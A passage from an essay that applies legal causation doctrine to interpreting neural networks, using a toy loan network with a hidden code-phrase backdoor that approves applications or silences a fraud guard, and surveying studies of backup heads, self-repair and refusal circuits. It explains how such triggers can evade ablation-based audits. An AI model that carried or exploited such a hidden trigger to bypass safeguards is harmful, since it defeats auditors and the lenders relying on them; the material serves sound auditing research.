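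To find the cause, we can hold S at 0 and delete the phrase. The score falls to −2, and the network refuses. The Halpern–Pearl definition permits this because S, the variable held fixed (the witness), keeps its actual value. No witness makes the approval depend on the record. With T held at 1, the network approves whatever the record is. The code phrase was therefore the only cause of the approval.

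In the reverse case, S switches off T, so S = *s* and T = *t* × (1 − S). The table compares these two networks with the one from the discussion of overdetermination in which an extra unit, R, capped the score at 1. All three receive an application with both a good record and the phrase.

| | Case 4: T silences S | Mirror: S silences T | Levelling-off network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
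| Score with a bad record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score without the phrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with neither | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Actual values of S and T | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Score without the phrase, S held at its actual value | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with a bad record, T held at its actual value | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Cause of the approval | phrase | record | both, under the NESS test |

The three networks give the same score for every possible application, so an auditor who could submit applications but not look inside could never tell them apart. Ablating the routes one at a time doesn't help either, since removing S or T alone leaves the score at 1 in all three.

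Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) has the same difficulty. In each network, the record and the phrase would each have been a but-for cause without the other, so Section 27 counts both as causes. It also requires that each act would have caused the harm *at the same time* without the other. This excludes a fire that arrives an hour late, but it doesn't exclude the inactive route in a network that produces its decision at the same point whichever route is active.

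Wright and Puppe criticise section 27 for setting competing conditions aside without first establishing whether they reinforced the defendant's conduct or cut it off. They think its official comments contain a better test. Wright had earlier found a similar problem in the Restatement (Second), which required two forces that were each sufficient for the harm. If "sufficient" includes a fire that *would have* burned the house, the late fire is a cause. If it includes only a fire that was actually sufficient, the late fire doesn't qualify, and neither fire is a cause because the rule requires both to be sufficient.

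### Lawful and causal sufficiency

Wright designed the NESS test to handle preemption, but Fumerton and Kress argue that it succeeds only on one reading of "sufficient". They call a condition lawfully sufficient for a result if the condition and the laws of nature together guarantee that result. Suppose a collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port. A second bridge has also collapsed farther along the route, but the ship never gets that far, so the second collapse does not delay it. Yet the second blockage, the ship's position and the lack of another route together guarantee that the ship cannot reach port. The second collapse therefore passes the NESS test if sufficiency means lawful sufficiency.

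The good record in Case 4 is like the second bridge. It guarantees approval whether or not the phrase is present, since the network approves through S without the phrase and through T with it. The record is an actual condition, it is sufficient for the approval, and the set would not be sufficient without it. It therefore meets all three requirements of the NESS test, although route S contributed nothing.

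An effect can also guarantee its cause. Given the angle of the sun, the length of a flagpole's shadow guarantees the pole's height, but the shadow does not cause that height.

Wright's reply is that a set is causally sufficient only if every step in the relevant causal process actually occurred. Death by poisoned tea requires the victim to drink the tea, and Mary did not. Destruction by fire requires a house to be standing when the fire arrives. We can test this reply by writing out the steps in Case 4:

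1. For the record, *s* = 1 should make S = 1, which should push the score above zero. But S was 0, so the process stopped at the first step.
2. For the phrase, *t* = 1 made T = 1, which pushed the score above zero. Every step occurred.

Under Wright's version of the test, therefore, only the phrase is a cause, and in the mirror case only the record is. In the levelling-off network, both processes run to completion, so the phrase and the record are both causes.

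Fumerton and Kress object that this reply may be circular. If we need to know which laws are causal before we can apply the test, it comes close to "defining causation as causation". The objection is serious for a philosophical analysis but less so for an auditor, who doesn't need to define causation from scratch. The network's equations show which values it computes from which others, and an experimenter can check each step by intervening on it.

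The auditor's bigger problem is deciding what counts as a step. If we describe Case 4 only by its inputs and output, the rule is "approve if the record is good or the phrase is present". Then the record leads to the approval in a single step, and that step occurred. We get the right answer only if we include the point where T turns off S, and nobody has a complete list of such points for a large model.

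Chance creates a further difficulty. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that explodes when a radioactive atom decays, which could take minutes or thousands of years. It goes off after five minutes and destroys a house. A neighbour had planted an ordinary bomb that would have exploded ten minutes later. The first bomb plainly destroyed the house, but it was neither sufficient for the destruction, because the decay was random, nor necessary, because the second bomb would have destroyed the house anyway. A language model that samples its words at random could raise the same problem if nobody recorded the seed. The investigator could only estimate how much each mechanism raised the probability of the output.

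### Evidence that something was blocked

A component whose removal changes nothing may have been preempted, may have been one of several contributors, or may have had nothing to do with the output. Dyrkolbotn argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) that we should call a possible cause preempted only if we have independent evidence that something blocked it.

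Dyrkolbotn gives another poisoning example. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane's dose is not even part of a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's dose becomes part of a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's contribution should depend on what else Julie could have done. Nothing blocked Jane's poison, so he thinks we should accept that it contributed.

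The same thing can happen when a researcher chooses a replacement value for an ablation. In the version of the loan network that scores 3S + T − 2, take an applicant with a good record and the phrase. If we replace S with 0, the network refuses, so S is a cause on its own and T is not part of any cause. If we replace S with an average of 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the network still approves. It refuses only if we also remove T, so the choice of replacement value for S has made T part of a joint cause.

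Case 4 meets Dyrkolbotn's requirement because S is 0 even though the applicant has a good record, and S returns to 1 when T is removed. Together, these observations show that T was blocking S. Finding only that the approval survives the removal of S would not show this.

### When both processes finish

Time order doesn't help identify the cause if neither process interrupts the other. Jonathan Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) discusses a case in which a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders, but they always obey the higher-ranking officer. It seems natural to say that they advanced because of the major's order, which trumped the sergeant's.

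Wright's test might still give the right answer, but only if we state the relevant causal law in full. If soldiers obey a sergeant only when no superior officer is giving orders, then one condition for the sergeant's order to work was missing. Whoever applies the test has to know about that exception first.

An investigator can also change an order instead of removing it. Mueller notes that the philosopher David Lewis came to define causation in terms of influence on how an effect occurs. If only the major shouts "Retreat!", the soldiers retreat, but if only the sergeant does, they still advance. Similarly, when a developer and a user have both asked a language model to answer in French, an investigator could change each request to German in turn to see which one the model follows when they conflict. The investigator could then reasonably infer, though not with certainty, that the same request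 controlled the answer when the two agreed.

The loan network's inputs have no third option to switch to, but it does allow us to look at trumping more closely. Suppose S = *s* and T = *t*, and the network gives T priority only when it computes the score:

score = 3T + 3S × (1 − T) − 2

With a good record and the phrase, S and T are both 1 and the score is 1. The formula that gives T priority over S multiplies out to 3S + 3T − 3ST − 2, and so does the formula that gives S priority over T. "T trumped S" and "S trumped T" therefore describe the same calculation, and nothing in the network makes one description more accurate than the other.

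If the network instead calculates S × (1 − T) in a separate unit before adding up the score, that unit's value is 0. The record's influence stops at that unit, so this is ordinary preemption. At least in this network, apparent trumping is either preemption or overdetermination.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Preemption also occurs in real language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the name-completion task described earlier, in which GPT-2-small works out that Mary gave the apple to John. They found three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. When they replaced all three heads' outputs with their averages over similar sentences with unrelated names, the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one fell by only about 5%.

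Other heads had made up most of the difference. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers, which do little to promote the name while the main heads are working. Mueller classifies this as preemption. On an ordinary sentence, the main name movers correspond to the fire that burned the house, and the backups to the fire that arrived too late.

Wang and colleagues included all eight backups in their circuit of 26 heads. Including them makes sense when describing how the model *can* perform the task, because a circuit without them would respond differently to damage, but it does not make them causes of a particular answer. Stapleton's legal test of imagining factors away one by one has the same limitation. If we imagine away Dave's shot, the poisoned tea becomes decisive, so the test counts Bob as a cause of Mary's death.

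McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual statements to complete, then measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly raised the answer's score and by how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. The two measures often disagreed, because removing one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more.

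Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, may partly explain backups. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Hydra effect also appeared in models trained without dropout.

Researchers now use the term self-repair for any recovery after an ablation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They found that self-repair was widespread but incomplete, and that its size varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and removing a head increased the score that the head had been supporting.

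Some self-repair doesn't involve a backup. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2-small that lowers the score of a word when the word has appeared in the text and earlier layers are already predicting it. If a researcher removes the head that was promoting the word, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the score partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues found that this accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name-completion task.

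Suppose one component adds 3 points to a score and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 1 rather than 3. An investigator might wrongly conclude that a backup had supplied the other 2 points, when nothing else was promoting the output.

Rushing and Nanda describe another source of self-repair. Before a language model converts its final activations into scores for words, it rescales them according to their overall size. Removing a component can make the total smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. They found that this could restore up to 30% of an attention head's direct effect. So when an output survives a removal, the investigator has a reason to look for a backup, but still needs to find a component that became more active and check that it supplied the missing support.

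### How to stop a backup from waking

Ablating the main component can itself activate a backup, because the backup responds to the main component's output. The experiment therefore measures the main component's contribution minus whatever the backup adds in response to the ablation.

Freezing the other components separates the two effects. Let *y*(*x*) be the score on an input *x*, and let S(*x*) be the value of S on the original run. For Case 4,

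total effect of T = *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*; T ← 0) = 1 − 1 = 0

direct effect of T = *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*; T ← 0, S ← S(*x*)) = 1 − (−2) = 3

The total effect includes S's recovery, and the direct effect excludes it. The difference between them, 3, is the amount of self-repair.

Freezing every other component can hide T's effect, because T might work through some of them. If T's output reaches the score through a relay, U, and we freeze U as well as S, removing T has no effect and we miss the cause. To decide what to freeze, an investigator can ablate the suspected cause and see which other components change. Components that start supporting the output may be backups, while any that stop supporting it may be links in the chain. The investigator can then freeze the possible backups at their original values and repeat the ablation.

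Freezing also improves on a rule that Stapleton proposed to stop her test from counting preempted conditions as causes. Her rule forbids a claimant from imagining away any factor that completely preempted the defendant's conduct. Wright objects that to apply the rule, we would already need to know which factor preempted which. Freezing does not require that knowledge in advance, because an investigator can try freezing different sets of components and see whether any of them reveals an effect.

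In Case 4, freezing creates a state that no application could produce, in which the record is good but both routes are inactive. This state carries the same risk as other unnatural states.

Sometimes the investigator can avoid this by intervening later in the chain. If T silences S and then acts through U, removing U leaves T active and S silent. The score becomes −2, so the approval depended on U, which in turn depended on T. This follows Lewis's early idea of tracing dependence one step at a time. Wright and Puppe accept that it works when the main cause cuts off its rival before the last step, but not when only the effect itself cuts off the rival.

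Tracing dependence step by step can also identify too many causes. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Mueller expects that in neural networks, too, each step will often depend on the one before without the last depending on the first, unless all the influence passes through a single bottleneck.

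### Layer order in place of time order

The layers of a language model run in a fixed order, which gives investigators something like the timeline that courts use. While the model is computing a single word, a component can affect only later layers. A head in layer 10 therefore cannot have suppressed a head in layer 9, and two heads in the same layer cannot suppress each other.

In the name-mover example, two of the three main name movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10. Two of the eight backups are also in layer 9, so ablating the main heads cannot have changed what those two write. They may become more important when the main heads are missing, but they are better described as small contributors than as preempted causes. The other six backups are in layers 10 and 11, where at least some of the main heads could have affected them.

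Layer order can therefore rule out some explanations, but it cannot identify the cause on its own. An early component's contribution travels forward with the others, and a later layer can still cancel it, much as the second enemy in the desert emptied the poisoned keg. The fire case differs because the first fire leaves nothing for a later one to burn.

When a model writes a long answer, its mechanisms can again act at different times. Suppose one mechanism makes the model write "approved" in its first sentence, and another would have made it write the same word in its third. Once written, the word may prevent the second mechanism from having any effect, just as the destruction of the house leaves nothing for the second fire to burn.

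An investigator can handle this by asking what produced the word where it actually appeared, given the preceding text. This rules out the later mechanism, which was not active at that point. But the test works only if the mechanisms would have acted at different points. A backup might have produced the same word in the same place, just as the poison would have killed Mary at the very moment of the shot, and then the investigator still has to look inside the network.

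## Safeguards that failed to act

A hidden trigger can cause an approval by pushing a score up or by switching off something that would have stopped the approval. Philosophers call the second case double prevention, because one thing prevents another from preventing a result. For example, a swimmer drowns after somebody ties up the lifeguard who would have saved her. An omission, by contrast, is a failure to act, as when the lifeguard sees the swimmer struggling and stays in the chair.

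### How courts treat omissions

Courts treat these cases less consistently than positive acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who fail to prevent a harm are usually not liable for it, even if they could have prevented it by acting. The main exceptions are people who have a special relationship with the victim, have undertaken to help, or created the danger. Someone who ties up a lifeguard, leaving a swimmer to drown, is often liable even if none of these exceptions applies, because courts see the act as causing the death. But courts sometimes treat a double prevention, which stops something that would have prevented a harm, like an omission if it seems closer to letting the harm happen than to doing it.

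It can be hard to say whether something was an act or an omission. David Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, gives the example of a railway that runs a steam engine without a spark arrester and starts a fire. The railway ran a dangerous engine, which is an act, and failed to fit a safety device, which is an omission. Fischer resolves this by looking at what the claimant says was wrong. If running the engine was careless only because it had no arrester, the case is about an omission.

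The claimant must then prove both that a spark from the engine lit the fire and that an arrester would have caught that spark. The second is easy to prove if arresters stop 99.9% of sparks and much harder if they stop 70%. In *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad* (1920), a barge captain who couldn't swim fell overboard and sank before anyone could have thrown him a life buoy. The owner had not supplied one, but the court found no evidence that a buoy would have saved him.

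The rules differ more when a harm has several possible causes. The table follows the encyclopedia's summary, and its omissions column covers only people who had a legal duty to act.

| | Acts | Omissions | Double preventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each was needed for the harm | liable | liable | liable |
| Each was enough by itself | almost always liable | usually not liable | usually not liable |
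| One cut off the other | only the one that did so is liable | supposedly impossible | only the one that did so is liable |

The law is lenient towards omissions partly because it is reluctant to order people to help strangers, and that reason doesn't apply to a neural network.

### A guard that the code phrase silences

To build double prevention into the loan network, we need a third input, *g*, which is 1 if the application contains a warning sign of fraud and 0 if not. A guard, G, responds to the warning sign unless the code phrase is present:

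S = *s*, G = *g* × (1 − *t*), score = 3S − 2 − 4G

| | Good record (*s*) | Warning sign (*g*) | Code phrase (*t*) | Guard (G) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| Guard works | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | refuse |
| Guard silenced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| Guard silenced, bad record | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | refuse |
| Phrase with nothing to silence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |

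The third row shows the disputed approval. Without the phrase the score would have been −3, so the phrase was a but-for cause. The good record was also a but-for cause, because without it the score would have been −2. In the last row the phrase made no difference, just as tying up a lifeguard makes no difference on a day when nobody swims.

Ablation can easily miss the guard's failure, because G is already zero and setting it to zero changes nothing. An auditor who removed S and then G would conclude that the good record was the only cause. To detect the failure, the auditor has to restore the guard by patching in its value from a run on the same application without the phrase. The score then falls to −3.

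Freezing other components reveals the cause in Case 4 but hides it here. If we hold G at 0 and delete the phrase, the score stays at 1. The phrase therefore has a total effect of 4 and a direct effect of 0, the reverse of the pattern in Case 4. An auditor who uses only one of these measures will miss one of the two backdoors.

### Whether the approval came from the sanctioned route

The philosopher Ned Hall, who devised the example of the boulder and the hiker, argues that the word "cause" covers two different relations. One event *produces* another if a chain of intermediate events leads from the first to the second. An event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without it. The two relations usually occur together, but preemption involves production without dependence, as in Case 4, where the phrase produced an approval that did not depend on it. Double prevention involves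 dependence without production. In one of Hall's examples, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would have destroyed a bomber. The bombing depends on the fighter pilot, who does nothing to produce it.

On the production view, the disputed approval came from the sanctioned route. The record supplied all 3 points that raised the score, just as it does in an ordinary approval. Christiano's formula gives the same result. Measured against the earlier trusted set, which contains no warning signs, the disputed score is 1.5 above average, as in Case 1, and all of the difference comes through S. In a passage that Wright quotes, Mill took a similar view of a sentry whose absence lets the enemy surprise an army. He wrote that the absence was "no producing cause" of the surprise, only the lack of something that would have prevented it.

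The first argument for the other answer is that the approval depended on the phrase, since the network would have refused this applicant without it. A bank that accepts good records as grounds for a loan also probably assumes that its fraud guard is working. Mill himself counted the absence of preventing causes as part of the whole cause. Silencing the guard was also a real step in the computation, and it never occurs in the trusted set.

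There is a further reason to doubt that production can settle the matter in a network. The engineers could have built the guard the other way round, as a clearance unit H that writes 1 unless it finds an unexcused warning sign:

H = 1 − *g* × (1 − *t*), score = 3S − 6 + 4H

Every application gets the same score as before, but the phrase now helps produce the approval by turning H from 0 to 1, which adds 4 points. Tying up a lifeguard is physically different from pushing a swimmer under, but whether a unit signals danger with a 1 or a 0 is an arbitrary choice.

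Dependence is therefore the better guide for an auditor looking for hidden triggers. The most informative finding would report both that the good record supplied the points and that the approval depended on the phrase suppressing the safeguard.

### The driver who didn't brake

But-for dependence is less helpful when two safeguards fail together. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a rental company had failed to discover that a car's brakes were bad, and the driver failed to apply them before hitting a pedestrian. Neither failure passes the but-for test, because the driver would not have used working brakes and applying the bad brakes would not have prevented the accident. The Alabama Supreme Court held that the company's negligence did not cause the accident.

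Wright at first defended that result. Brakes work only when somebody presses the pedal, so the driver's failure to press it came first in the causal sequence and preempted the company's failure. He contrasted this with an example from Hart and Honoré, in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire, and neither does. Each switch works independently of the other, so both failures are causes of the fire.

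David Fischer had shown that an earlier version of Wright's argument works as well in reverse. Failing to press the pedal matters only if the brakes work, and these did not, so we could equally say that the company's failure preempted the driver's. He concluded that the facts alone can't settle such cases and that courts should decide them on policy grounds, often by letting a jury use the substantial factor test to apply its own sense of fairness.

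Wright later changed his mind. In 2022 he argued that the brakes had priority because they failed earlier, according to the philosopher Enno Fischer's *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*.

Enno Fischer models the case with equations. Let R be 1 if the company repaired the brakes and P be 1 if the driver pressed the pedal. The brakes operate if R and P are both 1, and otherwise the car hits the pedestrian. Swapping R and P leaves this model unchanged, so any definition that relies only on the equations must treat the two failures alike. Each failure is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition and part of a joint cause under the modified definition.

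Further facts could distinguish the driver's role from the company's. For example, the driver might also have been able to swerve. If we hold fixed that the brakes did not operate, the accident still depends on whether the driver swerved, but not on whether the company repaired the brakes. The driver's conduct is then the only actual cause.

The encyclopedia reports the legal philosopher Michael Moore's view that one omission can never preempt another. In the brakes case, this view rules out both of Wright's answers. It treats the two omissions as each enough for the accident, and courts usually hold nobody liable for such omissions.

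Of these answers, Enno Fischer's is the most useful for networks, because it turns the dispute into a question about how the parts connect.

### A guard with two parts

A guard in a network might need both a detector, D, to notice the warning sign and a blocker, B, to act on it. Suppose both must be 1 for the guard to work:

score = 3S − 2 − 4DB

An applicant with a good record submits an application that contains a warning sign. The code phrase silences the detector, and an unrelated fault has disabled the blocker. D and B are both 0, so the score is 1 and the network approves the application. Restoring either part alone leaves the score at 1, but restoring both lowers it to −3. This case has the same structure as the brakes case, with the detector in place of the driver and the blocker in place of the brakes.

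Different wiring can break the tie without changing any score. Imagine an extra unit, F, that is 1 when the detector raises an alarm and the blocker does not respond:

F = D × (1 − B), score = 3S − 2 − 4(D − F)

Since D − F always equals DB, this network gives the same scores as the first. But if we hold F at its actual value of 0 and restore the detector, the score falls to −3. Restoring the blocker doesn't lower the score, whatever we hold fixed, because the detector is still silent. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the detector's failure is now the only cause, which matches Wright's original answer about the driver. If the unit instead recorded a working blocker with no alarm, the blocker's failure would be the only cause.

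Enno Fischer considers a similar model of the car, in which the brakes count as failing only if someone tries to use them. He doubts that it describes the accident correctly, because he can't see what physical process would connect the driver's inaction to the injury without going through the brakes. In a network, an auditor can check whether a unit like F exists.

Even so, the bank should not repair only the part identified as the single cause. In the network with F, if the bank restores the detector but not the blocker, F rises to 1 and the loan still goes through.

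### The refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues found a double prevention in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied why the model sometimes invents facts. By default, a user's question activates features that make the model decline to answer. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress those default features. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

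The word "basketball" comes from what the model has learned about Jordan, not from the "known answer" features. In Hall's terms, recall produces the answer, but the answer also depends on Jordan's name switching off the refusal.

To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" ones while the model processed the question about Batkin. With either change, the model fairly consistently replied that Batkin played chess. Although unrelated to chess, each change removed an obstacle to answering, and the model then gave whichever answer had the most support, however weak.

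"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that some of the model's natural mistakes happen because a familiar name suppresses its default refusal to answer. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image classification paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

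Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Strongly activating the "unknown" feature could make the model decline to answer, and strongly activating the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a person who does not exist. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested these features and confirmed that strong activation works. Boosting the "unknown" feature raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unfamiliar names from 33% to 79%.

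Setting the same feature to a value near the top of its natural range raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The feature for known names also had little effect. The model's answers were 11.2 points more accurate when a question used something's common name rather than a rare alias. Copying the model's whole internal state at the name from the common-name question into the alias question recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none.

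So a feature may be able to switch a refusal on or off without doing so in ordinary use. Che and Li did not test Claude, and their result does not refute Lindsey and colleagues' account. But it does mean the Batkin experiment is better evidence of what the "known answer" features can do than of what they did when the model answered about Jordan. A stronger test would set the features to values that occur naturally.

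A refusal can also be active and still fail to prevent an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models using questions that have no answer, or that the accompanying text does not answer. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared the scores of the highest-scoring word for starting an answer and the highest-scoring word for starting a refusal. On average, the answer word scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

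In every model tested, a small group of components controlled the margin. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promoted refusal acted later, often too weakly to reverse the lead that answering already had. Moderately amplifying the refusal components cut the rate of unjustified answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of unjustified refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate the unjustified answers.

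If the loan network's guard subtracted 0.5 instead of 4, an applicant with a good record and a warning sign would score 0.5 with the guard fully active, and the network would approve the loan. Adding the code phrase would turn off the guard and raise the score to 1, but the phrase would not be a but-for cause of the approval because the guard, like the missing buoy in *Grimstad*, would not have prevented the outcome.

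## Which mechanisms there are and which are sanctioned

When a court asks what caused a harm, it usually already knows who the parties are and which conduct the claimant says was wrongful. In *Doull*, for example, a family sued a particular nurse practitioner over a particular lapse. The loan network seems equally clear only because we are told that it has two routes and that the bank accepts one of them. A trained network doesn't come with this information. Someone has to divide it into mechanisms and decide which are acceptable, and either choice can change the answer to the causal question.

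### Features that share neurons

A trained network rarely has a separate neuron for each feature. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, partly because a large network has to represent more features than it has neurons.

We can rebuild the loan network this way, with two neurons, P and Q, that each respond to both the good record and the code phrase:

P = *s* + 2*t*, Q = 2*s* + *t*, score = P + Q − 2

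P and Q always add up to 3*s* + 3*t*, so every application gets the same score as before. The table lists the causes of each approval under three ways of dividing the network, where removing a part means setting its value to zero.

| What counts as a part | Case 1: good record | Case 2: code phrase | Case 3: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature | record | phrase | record and phrase, under the NESS test |
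| Each neuron | P and Q | P and Q | P and Q, under the NESS test |
| The two neurons as a pair | the pair | the pair | the pair |

In Case 1, P is 1 and Q is 2. Without P the score is 0, and without Q it is −1. The network refuses the loan if either neuron is removed, so both are but-for causes. In Case 2 the two values are swapped, and both neurons are again but-for causes. An auditor who ablates neurons one at a time will therefore report the same causes for a legitimate approval and for one that came from the backdoor.

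Treating the neurons as a pair changes the result for Case 3. Removing the pair always gives −2, so the pair is a but-for cause of the approval, even though neither neuron is one by itself. The court in *Warren v. Parkhurst* similarly treated twenty-six mill owners as if they had acted together.

Everything in the table is true, but only the division into features reveals the backdoor. To find the backdoor, the auditor has to compute 2P − Q, which is 3 when the phrase is present and 0 when it is absent. Researchers have methods that search for such combinations, but for a large model they have no list of correct combinations to check the results against.

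An experiment that changes only the input avoids this problem. Deleting the phrase in Case 2 produces a refusal however we divide the network. But changing the input can't settle every case, because Case 4 and its mirror gave the same score for every application and differed only internally.

### Parts that serve many tasks

Attention heads and whole blocks of neurons may be too general to identify a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports experiments with five language models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. The researchers extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of each task. A median of 88.6% of an example's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of that task's examples. But the other tasks relied on largely the same parts. Under one of the two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit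 reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, were specific to a task, but only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. Most outputs will therefore seem to have the usual mechanism if we describe them by the large parts involved, but a new one if we describe them by single neurons.

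Even parts with a large effect may have nothing to do with the particular answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and zeroed the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. The model's preference for the correct answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the 12 chosen neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activity barely changed between questions, so there was no sign that it carried information about a particular answer, such as Paris. The answer depends on these neurons, as lighting a match depends on the oxygen in the room, but they don't explain why the model chose Paris over Stockholm.

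### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two investigators who agree on what counts as a part may still find different mechanisms, and both mechanisms may pass the usual checks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking for "either input, but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

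Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in this network with everything else deleted, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps consistent with each neuron's activity. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two recipes and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each recipe's steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the recipe, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both recipes matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways.

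Many of the 85 circuits may differ only in minor details, so the most troubling result is that two different recipes both passed a causal test. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four tasks.

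Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. They searched for a circuit that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, and each chose the right name every time. They also found a circuit of three connections. Whichever of the three they ruled out, they found another circuit that worked.

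They argue that these circuits are not backups, because all of them support the task side by side in the normal model. One of their own results counts against overdetermination, which this arrangement might suggest. When they deleted the first circuit and left everything else running, the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, even though almost all of the second circuit was still in place. If the circuits were like two merging fires, the second should have been enough.

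The 96 shared connections may have been essential, or the rest of the model may have interfered. Either way, a circuit that produces an output when everything else is set to zero did not necessarily produce that output in the intact model.

Yavuz's other experiment comes closer to a court's question because it examines single answers. It used questions that take two steps. In one, the model has to identify Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to reach the answer, the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activity from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one, such as "Simba". Patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

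These explanations are compatible. If changing either subset changes the answer, the original answer depended on both, so it would be a mistake to call one of them *the* cause. Separate subsets were also more common when the model had a weak preference for its answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when the preference was stronger). This makes sense because a weak preference is easier to overturn. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results.

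### What happens when two auditors disagree

European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether circuits could supply this documentation. The experiment applied one software library to GPT-2-small's name-completion task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. About half (7,561) produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered and how many components were involved.

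Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components concentrated in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) attributed it to a few components in the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, but two competent auditors would still contradict each other more than a quarter of the time.

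However, different circuits do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of words. The circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

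To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests distinguished them. So some auditors who disagree may be describing the same mechanism but leaving out different parts of it.

That can't explain all of Mahale's results. Mahale also compared what the circuits did, and they agreed barely more often than chance. The most likely reason for the difference is that Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the method the same, while Mahale varied the method. An auditor who compares two outputs using the same method can therefore be more confident in the result than two auditors who each choose their own. Both studies used small models and only one or two main tasks, so large models could have quite different rates of disagreement.

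### Whether legal models have the same problem

Legal causal models also depend on who draws them, and whoever chooses the variables seems able to determine the verdict. In the case of the driver who didn't brake, Enno Fischer could make the driver's conduct the only actual cause by adding a variable for whether the driver swerved.

One reply is that facts about the network determine which explanation of it is best, once an investigator has specified which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. This is consistent with the argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that no explanation of a network is correct for every purpose.

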